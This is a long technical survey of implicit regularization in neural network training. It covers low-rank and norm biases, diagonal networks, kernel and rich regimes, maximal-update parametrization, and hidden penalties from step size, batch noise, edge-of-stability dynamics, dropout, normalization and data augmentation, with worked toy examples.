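Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, showed that even for a single ReLU neuron, no measure describes the bias exactly, including measures that aren't norms. If a neuron's activation function always increases with its input, gradient flow finds the solution closest to its starting point, as in linear regression. This result doesn't hold for ReLU because ReLU is flat for negative inputs.

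In their example, the training inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0. For any γ ≥ 0, the weights (5, −1, s) fit perfectly whenever s is zero or negative, and the shortest fit has s = 0. Training starts from zero weights, and at first the neuron gives a positive output on the third input, so gradient flow pushes the third weight down. Once that output reaches zero, the third input stops affecting training and the third weight stays where it is. The final s is 0 for γ = 0, about −0.04 for γ = 1, about −0.11 for γ = 2 and about −0.21 for γ = 5.

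Suppose some function R of the weights describes the bias, so that training always ends at a fit with the smallest value of R. All four endpoints fit all four datasets, so R must be equal at all of them. Rotating and rescaling the data gives similar equalities between other weight vectors. Together, these equalities imply that R has the same value at every nonzero weight vector, so minimizing R cannot select one nonzero fit over another.

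The Euclidean norm still describes the bias approximately, though not exactly. Under gradient flow, the distance from the weights to any perfect fit never increases, because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. Let w* be the shortest perfect fit. If training starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit, the endpoint is no further from w* than zero was, so its length is at most twice that of w*. In the example with γ = 5, the endpoint is less than 0.1 percent longer than w*.

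The theorem also doesn't rule out descriptions that depend on the training data or hold only for certain datasets. For instance, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* describes a result for two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs are all perpendicular to one another. Under certain assumptions about initialization, gradient flow then finds the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm that fit the data perfectly. By the same reasoning, Vardi and Shamir's theorem doesn't rule out a tendency towards low rank on most datasets.

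### How far low rank extends to nonlinear networks

Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, looked for a bias toward low rank in a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs, trained on two examples. A first layer of rank 1 can fit both examples perfectly if the two units' weight vectors point in opposite directions and each unit responds to one example. But if the angle between the inputs is between 90 and 180 degrees and the two label vectors aren't multiples of each other, gradient flow from a small initialization never converges to such a solution. Once a unit responds to only one example, its weights move only in the direction of that input, so the two weight vectors never become exactly opposite.

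The condition on the angle holds half the time for inputs drawn at random from a circle. In simulations with inputs nearly at right angles, 79 of 288 runs reached a negligible loss, and none of these ended close to rank 1. Greedy low-rank learning was a good description of the linear network with the same layers, so the nonlinearity alone can remove the bias. The experiment provides little evidence about wide networks because the network had only two hidden units.

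For deep networks, Timor and colleagues obtained a positive result. They measured rank by the ratio of a layer's Frobenius norm to its largest singular value, which equals 1 only for a matrix of rank 1. Suppose a ReLU network with k layers fits the data, and each of its layers has a Frobenius norm of at most B. Among deeper networks with K layers that are at least as wide, consider the one that fits with the smallest total weight norm. Under mild conditions on the data, the harmonic mean of its layers' ratios is at most

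B^(k/K).

With k = 3 and B = 10, the bound is 1.26 for 30 layers and 1.02 for 300. A deeper network can spread the required amplification over more layers, so each layer needs a Frobenius norm only slightly above 1. The layers' largest singular values must average at least 1 to produce a large enough output, so little norm is left for the others. For classifiers with the largest possible margin, a similar bound approaches √2 instead of 1.

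Both bounds describe global optima, but training often doesn't find the largest margin. Without weight decay, gradient descent on the squared loss isn't known to minimize the weight norm of a ReLU network. The bounds also concern averages across layers, so a few layers could still have high rank.

Residual connections can change the conclusion. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli found that the global optima of residual networks with weight decay are approximately collapsed. When ten classes are fully collapsed, their means span nine dimensions after their average is subtracted, so the features can't have very low rank.

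Other work extends rank beyond matrices. A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions, and its rank is the smallest number of products of vectors that add up to it. Razin and Cohen found in experiments that gradient descent on tensor factorizations also tends towards low rank. These factorizations correspond to certain convolutional networks with polynomial nonlinearities. Razin (2024) proved in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* that training such networks favours low rank, with a definition of rank that depends on the architecture.

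In the deep convolutional version, low rank means the network mostly combines information from nearby parts of the input. This is a disadvantage when the answer depends on distant parts, and Razin improved convolutional networks on such tasks by adding an explicit penalty that counteracts the bias. Razin also found that predictors of extremely low rank can fit standard image datasets. A bias towards low rank could therefore help explain why networks generalize on images, but this finding doesn't show that ordinary ReLU networks learn such predictors in training.

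## How initialization and parametrization decide which norm is minimized

No norm describes the bias of matrix products in general. When every layer is a diagonal matrix, however, the bias has an exact formula that depends on the size of the initial weights.

### From one norm to another

A diagonal linear network connects each input to its own hidden unit and adds up the results. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a version in which each weight of a linear model is a difference of squares,

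βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²,

and every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α. The model can represent any linear function, and it predicts zero at the start whatever α is.

Take the earlier equation, now written β₁ + 2β₂ = 5, with training input x = (1, 2) and current error e. Gradient flow on ½e² gives

duᵢ/dt = −2e xᵢ uᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2e xᵢ vᵢ.

Each parameter changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so these dynamics are multiplicative: uᵢ is α times some factor, and vᵢ is α divided by the same factor. If ν stands for −4 times the integral of e over time, then

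βᵢ = α²(e^(xᵢν) − e^(−xᵢν)) = 2α² sinh(xᵢν).

The two weights are therefore 2α² sinh ν and 2α² sinh 2ν, and training ends at the value of ν that fits the label. When α is large, a small ν fits the label. Because sinh is almost linear near zero, the weights end in a ratio of about 1 to 2, near (1, 2). When α is small, ν has to be large, where sinh grows exponentially. The second weight is then close to β₁²/α², so β₁ ends at about 1.58α, and the weights approach (0, 2.5) as α goes to zero.

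| Starting value α | Endpoint | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 2.51 | 2.49 |

The same calculation reveals what training minimizes. At the lowest point of a penalty along the line of solutions, the penalty's gradient must be a multiple of the training input. Here arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) equals xᵢν, which is such a multiple, so the penalty must have arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) as its derivative. Integrating gives

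α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z · arcsinh(z/2).

Woodworth and colleagues prove this for any number of examples, provided training reaches a perfect fit. For small z, q is close to z²/4, which gives the Euclidean norm. For large z, q grows like |z| log|z|. As α shrinks, the logarithm becomes nearly the same for every weight, which gives the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values.

Convergence to the second limit is slow. A single weight of 1 and a hundred weights of 0.01 have the same ℓ1 norm, but with α = 10⁻³ the exact penalty is 36 percent lower for the hundred small weights. With α = 10⁻⁶ it is still 17 percent lower. Woodworth and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier experiments on matrix factorization had trouble showing the small-initialization limit clearly.

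When only a few inputs, r out of d, determine the label, the least-ℓ1 solution predicts well from a number of random examples proportional to r log d, while the least-Euclidean solution needs a number proportional to d. But starting from very small weights also slows training, because the gradient is close to zero when all the weights are. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the best choice is the largest α at which the model still generalizes.

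Among parameters u and v that fit the data, those closest to initialization give the same solution as gradient flow in the limits of small and large α, but not in between. The penalty implied by minimizing this distance approaches the ℓ1 norm much faster as α shrinks than gradient flow's actual penalty does.

### Depth, uneven starts and finite steps

A deeper diagonal network replaces the squares with higher powers, βᵢ = uᵢᴰ − vᵢᴰ. Woodworth and colleagues prove that the bias still shifts from the Euclidean norm to the ℓ1 norm as α shrinks. When D ≥ 3, a polynomially small α is enough to come close to minimizing the ℓ1 norm, whereas D = 2 may require an exponentially small α.

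Weight decay has a different effect at these depths. A weight of size |β| needs a parameter of size |β|^(1/D), so penalizing squared parameters amounts to penalizing the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/D). Suppose that one weight of 1 fits the data, and so do two weights of 0.45. Gradient flow from a tiny start favors the pair, whose ℓ1 norm is 0.9. Weight decay at depth 3 favors the single weight, because its penalty is 1 and the pair's is 1.17.

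The parameters can start at different sizes. If u₁ and v₁ start at 2α and the other two at α, a large α leads to (2.5, 1.25) instead of (1, 2). A tiny α still leads to (0, 2.5), because the difference in starting sizes stops affecting the penalty as α goes to zero. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) finds that deep networks and general two-layer ones minimize a modified ℓ1 norm in this limit.

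The layers can also differ in scale. In an ordinary two-layer diagonal network, each β is a product ab, with one factor from each layer. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² at its initial value Δ, and the product changes at the rate

dβ/dt = −e x √(Δ² + 4β²).

If Δ is large, the rate hardly depends on β, as in plain linear regression. If Δ is zero, the rate is proportional to |β|, so the dynamics are multiplicative. A mismatch between the layers therefore acts like a large α. For example, starting the first layer at 2 and the second at 0 gives the same endpoint as α = 1 in the table.

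All of this assumes infinitely small steps. With steps of size η, each update multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient with respect to βᵢ. The product uᵢvᵢ, which gradient flow holds at α², shrinks by the factor 1 − 4η²gᵢ². Large gradients thus lower the effective starting value of the weights that training moves most, so the minimized norm penalizes those weights more. In the toy equation the second weight has twice the gradient of the first, so finite steps shift the solution toward the first. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, β₁ ends near 0.17 instead of 0.155, slightly further from the sparse solution.

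Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, prove that for these networks at any depth, gradient descent ends where gradient flow would have ended from a shifted start. The bound on the shift is proportional to the largest step size. They prove the same for SGD when all the weights are positive, and observe that the shift doesn't directly promote sparsity. In their experiments, gradient descent from a small initialization still recovered a vector with 3 nonzero entries out of 100 from 20 measurements.

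Gradient noise can have the opposite effect. Individual examples have nonzero gradients even for weights whose average gradient is close to zero, so under SGD the products uᵢvᵢ shrink for all the weights, much as if α were smaller. This fits earlier results. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites work in which a continuous-time model of SGD favours sparser solutions on diagonal networks than gradient flow does. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites theory in which large steps improve SGD on sparse regression but harm full-batch gradient descent.

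### Kernel and rich regimes in general

The two ends of the table are examples of regimes that exist in almost any model. Near its initial weights w₀, a network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + (gradient at w₀) · (w − w₀).

Training is in the kernel, or lazy, regime if this approximation stays accurate until training ends. The gradients then act as fixed features, whereas in the rich regime they adapt to the data.

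Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that the scale of the output decides between the two, and that the model need not be a wide network. For the squared loss, training is lazy whenever

κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖second derivative‖ / ‖first derivative‖²

is much smaller than 1, where y is the target and the derivatives are with respect to the weights. Suppose the initial output is zero and one multiplies the model's output by α. The second derivative grows by α and the squared first derivative by α², so κ falls by a factor of α. The weights need to move only 1/α as far to produce the same change in output, and over such a short distance the gradients barely change. In a homogeneous network, enlarging the initial weights has the same effect as enlarging the output. In the toy equation, starting at α = 10 means that no parameter has to change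 by more than about 0.5 percent, whereas from α = 0.1 the parameter u₂ grows to 1.56.

Width matters because the network's output is usually scaled according to it. Suppose a two-layer network sums the contributions of m hidden units and multiplies the sum by 1/√m. Each unit's contribution then has to change by only about 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount, so very wide networks become lazy. If the multiplier is 1/m instead, each contribution must change by a fixed amount at any width, so the features keep changing even in very wide networks. Chizat and colleagues trained both versions on data from a network with three hidden units. As width increased, test error grew with the 1/√m multiplier and stayed close to zero with the 1/m multiplier.

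Wide networks can be lazy even when their initial outputs are tiny. Woodworth and colleagues factorized a matrix as UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns and random entries of typical size α. The entries of the product start at about α²√k, but whether training is lazy depends on α²k, which is √k times larger. They tested this by completing 10 × 10 matrices of rank 1 from 60 known entries. Training found a matrix with close to the smallest nuclear norm when α²k was well below 1, but left the missing entries near their random starting values when α²k was well above 1.

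### Maximal-update parametrization

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) considers a family of rules for scaling a network's multipliers, initial weights and learning rates with its width. It proves that in the infinite-width limit, any such rule that keeps training stable and nontrivial either lets the features change or puts the network in the kernel regime, but not both. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends this result to Adam and similar optimizers, with a generalized kernel regime in place of the original one.

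Maximal-update parametrization (μP) is the rule that lets every layer change as much as possible without the outputs growing without bound as width increases. With Adam, it divides the hidden layers' learning rate by their width. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, and the changes to a unit's incoming weights tend to add up, so without the division their total effect would grow with width.

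Engineers use μP mainly because it lets them tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that researchers have validated this for transformers with up to 6.7 billion parameters. But *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training unless one also adjusts weight decay. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes a large evaluation that cast doubt on one of μP's assumptions and in which a different scaling did at least as well.

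Depth can also make a network lazy. In a network of L residual blocks, suppose each block multiplies its input by two weight matrices, scales the result by L^(−a) and adds it to the input. *MuCon* (2026) calculates that the part of each block's change that is nonlinear in the weights is L^(a−1) times the size of the linear part. With 100 blocks and a = ½, this factor is 0.1, and it shrinks further as depth grows. With a = 1 it stays constant, so the block doesn't become linear in its weights.

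### Which regime practical networks are in

Chizat and colleagues forced image networks into the kernel regime by multiplying their outputs by 10⁷, and compared them with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, kernel regime | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, kernel regime | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |

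Ordinary networks are clearly far from the kernel regime here. The table is weaker evidence about implicit bias, because the lazy networks didn't fit their training data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to very small eigenvalues in the linearized problem, which make some errors extremely slow to remove. Another group's linearized network reached 77.4 percent with a specially designed architecture.

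Woodworth and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, since all their networks fitted the training set perfectly. They trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying its standard initial weights by various factors. Test error was about 1.4 percent for factors up to 2 and about 2.4 percent for factors of 50 or more, close to the 2.7 percent they got by training only the output layer on fixed random features. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. In all these experiments the standard initialization lay just outside the kernel regime, so practical image networks appear to train in the rich regime, though not near the limit of very small initial weights.

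For large language models, the evidence is less direct. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that standard parametrization still dominates in practice, although in theory it leads to the kernel regime at infinite width with small steps. The paper suggests that practical networks escape this regime because their width is finite and their steps are larger than the theory allows. The success of μP in large transformers is consistent with rich training, but it doesn't measure how much the features change.

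### What a small weight norm means for the function

In the rich regime, the natural question is which functions a network can compute with small weights. The representation cost of a function is the smallest weight norm with which a given architecture can express it. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) calculated this cost for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and any number of units, using half the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, as the norm.

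A single unit outputs a · max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a kink and has slope aw on the other. Its cost is ½(a² + w²), which is at least |aw| and equals it when the two weights have the same size. A unit therefore costs as much as the change in slope it produces, and the cost of a whole network is at least the total change in slope, ∫|f″|. The slopes at the two ends give a second bound. Every unit contributes its aw to exactly one of them, so their sum can't exceed the total cost in size. Savarese and colleagues prove that the larger of the two bounds is always achievable:

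cost(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

A tent function through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), with sides that continue downward forever, has slopes 1 and −1. Its total change in slope is 2 and its end slopes cancel, so its norm is 2. If the function instead stays at zero outside the interval from 0 to 2, the slope goes from 0 to 1 to −1 to 0, and the norm is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The straight line f(x) = x has no kinks, but its end slopes add up to 2, so its norm is 2, because the network needs one unit for each direction.

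Joining the data points with straight lines and choosing suitable end slopes always gives the lowest possible cost, but other functions often achieve it too. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the function between x = 1 and x = 2 can be a straight line or the curve (x − 1)², and both choices give a cost of 2. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units on the same ten points, with slight weight decay. The networks learned different functions, both with the minimum cost of 4.35.

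With several inputs, a ReLU unit folds the function along a hyperplane (a line for two inputs, a plane for three), and the required norm adds up the strength of the folds over all hyperplanes. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie and Soudry, 2019) expresses this with the Radon transform, which integrates a function over every hyperplane. For d inputs, the Laplacian (the sum of second derivatives) is raised to the power (d + 1)/2 and applied to the function, and the required norm depends on the total absolute value of the Radon transform of the result. Sufficiently smooth functions have a finite required norm.

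Parhi and Nowak used the theory of splines, which are functions made of simple pieces joined together. Their penalty is similar but is zero for linear functions, which removes the end-slope term. They proved that there is always a function with the best trade-off between fit and penalty that a ReLU network can compute using a linear term and no more hidden units than training examples. With one input, this function is a spline made of straight pieces.

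In deep networks, representation cost is related to rank. A linear network with L layers produces a singular value σ with the smallest sum of squared weights when each layer contributes an equal factor of σ^(1/L), which adds Lσ^(2/L) to the sum. Divided by L, the contribution of any nonzero σ approaches 1 as depth grows, so the total divided by L approaches the rank. With 50 layers, the contribution divided by L is 1.20 for σ = 100 and 0.83 for σ = 0.01. Jacot extended this result in 2022 to deep ReLU networks, where the limit lies between two notions of rank for nonlinear functions: the largest number of independent directions in which the output responds to small changes in the input, and the smallest number of intermediate variables through which the function can be computed.

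### When training minimizes representation cost

These results describe the network with the smallest norm among those that fit the training data. Very slight weight decay selects that network, provided the optimizer finds the global minimum of the penalized loss.

Without weight decay, the norm that training minimizes depends on the loss and the initialization. For the logistic loss, the margin theorems for homogeneous networks guarantee convergence only to a stationary point of this norm-minimization problem. No such general guarantee holds for the squared loss. In diagonal networks of depth 3, for example, gradient flow from a tiny initialization provably minimizes the ℓ1 norm instead of the representation cost.

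The evidence for two-layer ReLU networks with one input is experimental. Woodworth and colleagues trained such networks, with 10,000 hidden units, on the squared loss without weight decay. With small initial weights, the learned functions connected the data points with straight lines, as expected from the representation cost, even when the relative scale of the two layers changed. Large initial weights instead produced smooth curves resembling cubic splines, whose shape depended on the relative scale of the layers.

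## Hidden penalties from step size, noise, dropout, normalization and augmentation

Most results so far describe gradient flow on the whole training set. Practical training takes finite steps on small batches, and often includes dropout, normalization layers and altered copies of the inputs. Each of these can change which solution training reaches, and several act approximately like a penalty added to the loss.

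### A finite step as a penalty on the gradient

Let g be the gradient of the loss L, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which determines how the gradient changes as the weights move. Starting from w, gradient flow for a time η reaches

w − ηg + ½η²Hg,

up to terms of order η³. The last term appears because the gradient changes along the way. Gradient descent uses the initial gradient for the whole step and reaches w − ηg, so a flow that matches it needs an extra velocity of −½ηHg. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so this extra velocity points downhill on (η/4)‖g‖². Each step of gradient descent therefore follows, up to an error of order η³, gradient flow on the modified loss

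L + (η/4)‖g‖².

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived this penalty and proposed it as a source of implicit bias.

The loss L = ½Sx², with curvature S, is a simple check. Its modified loss is ½S(1 + ηS/2)x². Starting from x = 1, one step or the equivalent time leads to:

| ηS | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Flow on the modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9000 | 0.9048 | 0.9003 |
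| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 2.1 | −1.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

For small steps, the penalty removes most of the error. But neither flow can cross zero, so both fail when gradient descent overshoots the minimum. They fail completely when ηS exceeds 2 and gradient descent diverges.

The penalty vanishes wherever the gradient does, so every solution with zero loss still has zero modified loss. It affects the outcome by changing the path. Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. If the input and the label are both 1, every pair with ab = 1 fits. Starting from (2, 0), training ends at:

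| Step size | Endpoint (a, b) | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely small | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | (2.04, 0.49) | 4.42 |
| 0.3 | (1.97, 0.51) | 4.14 |
| 0.5 | (1.46, 0.68) | 2.61 |

At a perfect fit, a² + b² is also the largest curvature of the loss, so larger steps lead to flatter solutions here. All four endpoints still compute the same function, because it depends only on the product ab. In the diagonal networks of the previous section, finite steps also change the learned function.

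In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Barrett and Dherin found that larger steps went with flatter minima and higher test accuracy. They also point out that local minima of the loss remain local minima of the modified loss, so the penalty doesn't help training escape them. The penalty is specific to gradient descent. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) finds that Adam's corresponding term involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and that it typically works against reducing this sum.

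### Small batches and noisy labels

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the analysis to training that goes through m batches once per epoch. By the time training reaches batch j, an earlier step on batch k has changed its gradient, which adds η²H_j g_k to the weights. On average over all orders of the batches, each pair of different batches contributes half of this amount. Gradient flow over the same total time also includes half of the terms in which j and k are the same batch. Removing those terms gives the modified loss

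L + (η/4) · mean of ‖g_k‖² = L + (η/4)‖g‖² + (η/4) · mean of ‖g_k − g‖².

The last term penalizes variation in the gradient between batches. When the batch size B is much smaller than the dataset, this term is proportional to η/B. This is consistent with the observation that different batch sizes give similar test accuracy if η/B stays the same.

Smith and colleagues tested the penalty by adding it to the loss of a residual network on CIFAR-10. At a small learning rate of 2⁻⁹, the penalty raised test accuracy, and its best strength was 2⁻⁶, which was also the best learning rate without it. The penalty also removed most of the advantage of large steps. Without it, test accuracy peaked at a learning rate 16 times the one that gave the highest training accuracy, but with it both peaked at the same learning rate.

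The agreement is surprising because the proof requires mη to be small. With 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 2⁻⁶, mη is about 24. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the terms they leave out may matter at practical learning rates.

At an interpolating solution, every example's gradient is zero, so the batches no longer disagree and the weights stop moving. Label noise prevents this. In the model with two weights, a step with current error e changes a to a + ηeb and b to b + ηea, so it multiplies a² − b² by exactly

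1 − η²e².

Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, derive this identity for any batch. With clean labels, e goes to zero and a² − b² stops changing. If every step instead adds fresh noise of +0.5 or −0.5 to the label, e never settles at zero and a² − b² keeps shrinking. With η = 0.01, it halves about every 27,000 steps, while ab stays close to 1. The weights drift along the curve of solutions towards its flattest point, (1, 1).

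The minibatch formula suggests what happens in larger models. Suppose a model f fits its training data and the loss is half the squared error. Fresh label noise of variance s² gives example i a gradient with an average squared length of s²‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. For batches of one example, the penalty becomes

(ηs²/4) · mean of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖².

This mean differs between solutions that fit the training data exactly, so the weights keep moving towards those whose predictions change less when the weights change slightly. At an exact fit, the mean equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, a measure of overall curvature. Aladrah and colleagues cite earlier work in which label noise favours flatter solutions.

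### Whether good generalization needs noise

Geiping and colleagues (2021) argued in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* that networks can generalize well without the noise in SGD. They trained modern image networks on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and reached accuracy comparable to SGD by adding an explicit penalty on gradient norms, clipping large gradients and training for longer.

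This shows that a network can generalize well without random batches, at least on CIFAR-10. Noise may still have an effect in ordinary training, where nobody adds the penalty by hand. The result supports the modified-loss account, in which small batches help mainly through a penalty that one can write down.

An experiment by Smith and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took n small steps on each batch before moving to the next. To first order in the step size, this has the same effect as one step n times as large, including the same noise, but the hidden penalty is n times weaker. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5 percent with n = 1 to 88.8 percent with n = 16. If the amount of noise alone determined generalization, accuracy should have been similar in both cases.

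Using small batches still takes less compute than other ways to get the penalty. Smith and colleagues report that adding it explicitly typically made training take five to ten times as much compute.

### Large steps and the edge of stability

On a quadratic, gradient descent with step size η diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/η. For a neural network, the corresponding quantity is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. In full-batch training, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there, while the loss fluctuates in the short run but falls in the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01 whose sharpness reached 2/η = 200 after about 2,900 steps.

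They found that the flow with Barrett and Dherin's penalty is slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow before this point, but fails at the edge of stability. The reason training survives there lies in a third-order term. Suppose the weights oscillate around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction u, with current displacement x. The gradient is then approximately

∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄),

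where S is the sharpness. The middle term changes sign as the weights oscillate and averages to zero. The last one does not, so the oscillations push the weights towards lower sharpness. If the sharpness rises above 2/η, the oscillations grow until this push brings it back down.

Cohen and colleagues replace x² with its average and choose that average to keep the sharpness at 2/η. The result is gradient flow with the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness removed. Their derivation is informal, but this "central flow" closely predicted the long-run path of full-batch training on several practical architectures. At large step sizes, the hidden penalty is therefore on sharpness itself, and its strength adjusts during training.

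Noise lowers the level at which sharpness settles. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive the approximate level

S ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α),

where α is the rate at which the loss gradient would raise the sharpness, β is roughly the squared length of the sharpness gradient, and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. Noise keeps the oscillations going even when the sharpness is below 2/η, so the push towards flatter regions balances the rise at a lower level. Smaller batches have more noise and therefore lead to lower sharpness. Liao and colleagues report that measured gaps agreed with the formula for several kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

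These arguments take the rise in sharpness for granted. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an explanation of why training reaches 2/η at all. If a step moves the weights by d, and r is a weighted average of the curvature along that step, the loss changes by

−(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr).

Adding this up over a run shows that the average of r, weighted by ‖d‖², equals 2/η minus twice the total fall in the loss divided by the sum of ‖d‖². If the loss stays bounded and that sum grows without limit, the average must approach 2/η. But on a quadratic with curvature below 2/η, the steps shrink so fast that the sum stays finite, and r never approaches 2/η. The theorem therefore shows what value the average curvature must approach if training keeps taking substantial steps, but it doesn't explain why networks keep taking them. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that sharpness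 rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the effective learning rate allows it to increase.

### Dropout

Dropout has an exact penalty in linear regression. Suppose training keeps each input with probability p, divides the kept inputs by p, and sets the others to zero. The average prediction is then still w · x, but the prediction has a variance of ((1 − p)/p) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ². The average of half the squared error is therefore

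½(w · x − y)² + ((1 − p)/2p) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

This is ridge regression with a separate penalty for each weight, proportional to the mean square of its input over the training set.

When fitting w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, dropout with p = ½ adds ½(w₁² + 4w₂²) to the loss. This puts the minimum at (1.67, 0.83), where the prediction is 3.33 instead of 5. As dropout becomes rarer, the minimum moves to (2.5, 1.25), whereas gradient descent without dropout reaches (1, 2). Unlike gradient descent, dropout gives the same predictions whatever the units of the inputs, because changing a unit leaves wⱼxⱼ unchanged.

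### Normalization

A normalization layer subtracts the mean from its inputs and divides the result by their standard deviation, either across a batch or across the units of a layer. If it directly follows a layer with weights w, multiplying w by a positive number c also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by c, so the normalized output stays the same.

The loss then doesn't change along w, so its gradient g is perpendicular to w, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

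‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Every step of gradient descent therefore makes the weights longer. Only their direction affects the function, and one step turns that direction by an angle of about η‖g‖/‖w‖. For the same function, the gradient is inversely proportional to the length of the weights, so the effective step size is η/‖w‖², and doubling the weights has the same effect as dividing the learning rate by four.

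Here weight decay increases the effective step size by shortening w. This can't make the function simpler, because the function doesn't depend on the length of w. If weight decay shrinks w by a fraction ηλ at each step, the length settles where this shrinkage balances the growth from gradient updates, and each step then turns w by about √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or just over half a degree.

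Norm and sharpness are also poor measures of simplicity for such a layer. Multiplying its weights by c divides the curvature with respect to them by c², so increasing c can make the solution look arbitrarily flat without changing its predictions.

### Input noise and augmentation

Suppose training adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every input. For small σ, a Taylor expansion of the average of half the squared error gives

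½(f(x) − y)² + ½σ²‖∇ₓf(x)‖² + ½σ²(f(x) − y) · Δf(x),

where ∇ₓf is the gradient with respect to the input and Δf is the sum of second derivatives. Near a perfect fit the last term is negligible, which leaves a penalty on how steeply the function changes around the training inputs. For a linear model, ∇ₓf is w and Δf is zero, so the result is exactly ridge regression, with λ = σ² in the toy equation.

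Data augmentation usually makes structured changes instead, such as shifting or mirroring a photograph while keeping its label. For any random transformation T, the average loss splits into

½(average of f(Tx) − y)² + ½ · variance of f(Tx).

The variance penalizes predictions that change under the transformation. This penalty can be small even if the transformation moves the input far, whereas isotropic noise penalizes changes in the prediction along every input direction. The resulting invariance is approximate, and the penalty applies only to the chosen transformations of the training inputs.

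Augmentation can also remove a tie between solutions. If swapping the two inputs should not change the answer, augmentation gives the training example (1, 2) with label 5 a copy, (2, 1), with the same label. Only the weights (5/3, 5/3) fit both examples, so the choice of solution no longer depends on the optimizer. This bias comes from human knowledge about the task, which augmentation adds to the data.

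### Estimating a hidden penalty

Few penalties in practical networks have an exact formula. Rudoler and colleagues estimate them by assuming that the trained weights minimize the loss L plus some unknown penalty R. At such a minimum,

∇R = −∇L.

One chooses a family of penalties with adjustable coefficients, computes the gradients of the loss and the penalties at the trained weights, and fits the coefficients by least squares. Each weight gives one equation. A score like R² measures how much of the loss gradient's squared norm the fitted penalty explains. The method can also use the training path by comparing each weight update with the update expected without the hidden penalty.

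The estimates were accurate when the explicit penalties on the absolute and squared weights of a ReLU network were of intermediate strength. Very weak penalties left too little signal. Strong penalties pushed many weights close to zero, where the smoothed absolute-value penalty was indistinguishable from the squared one.

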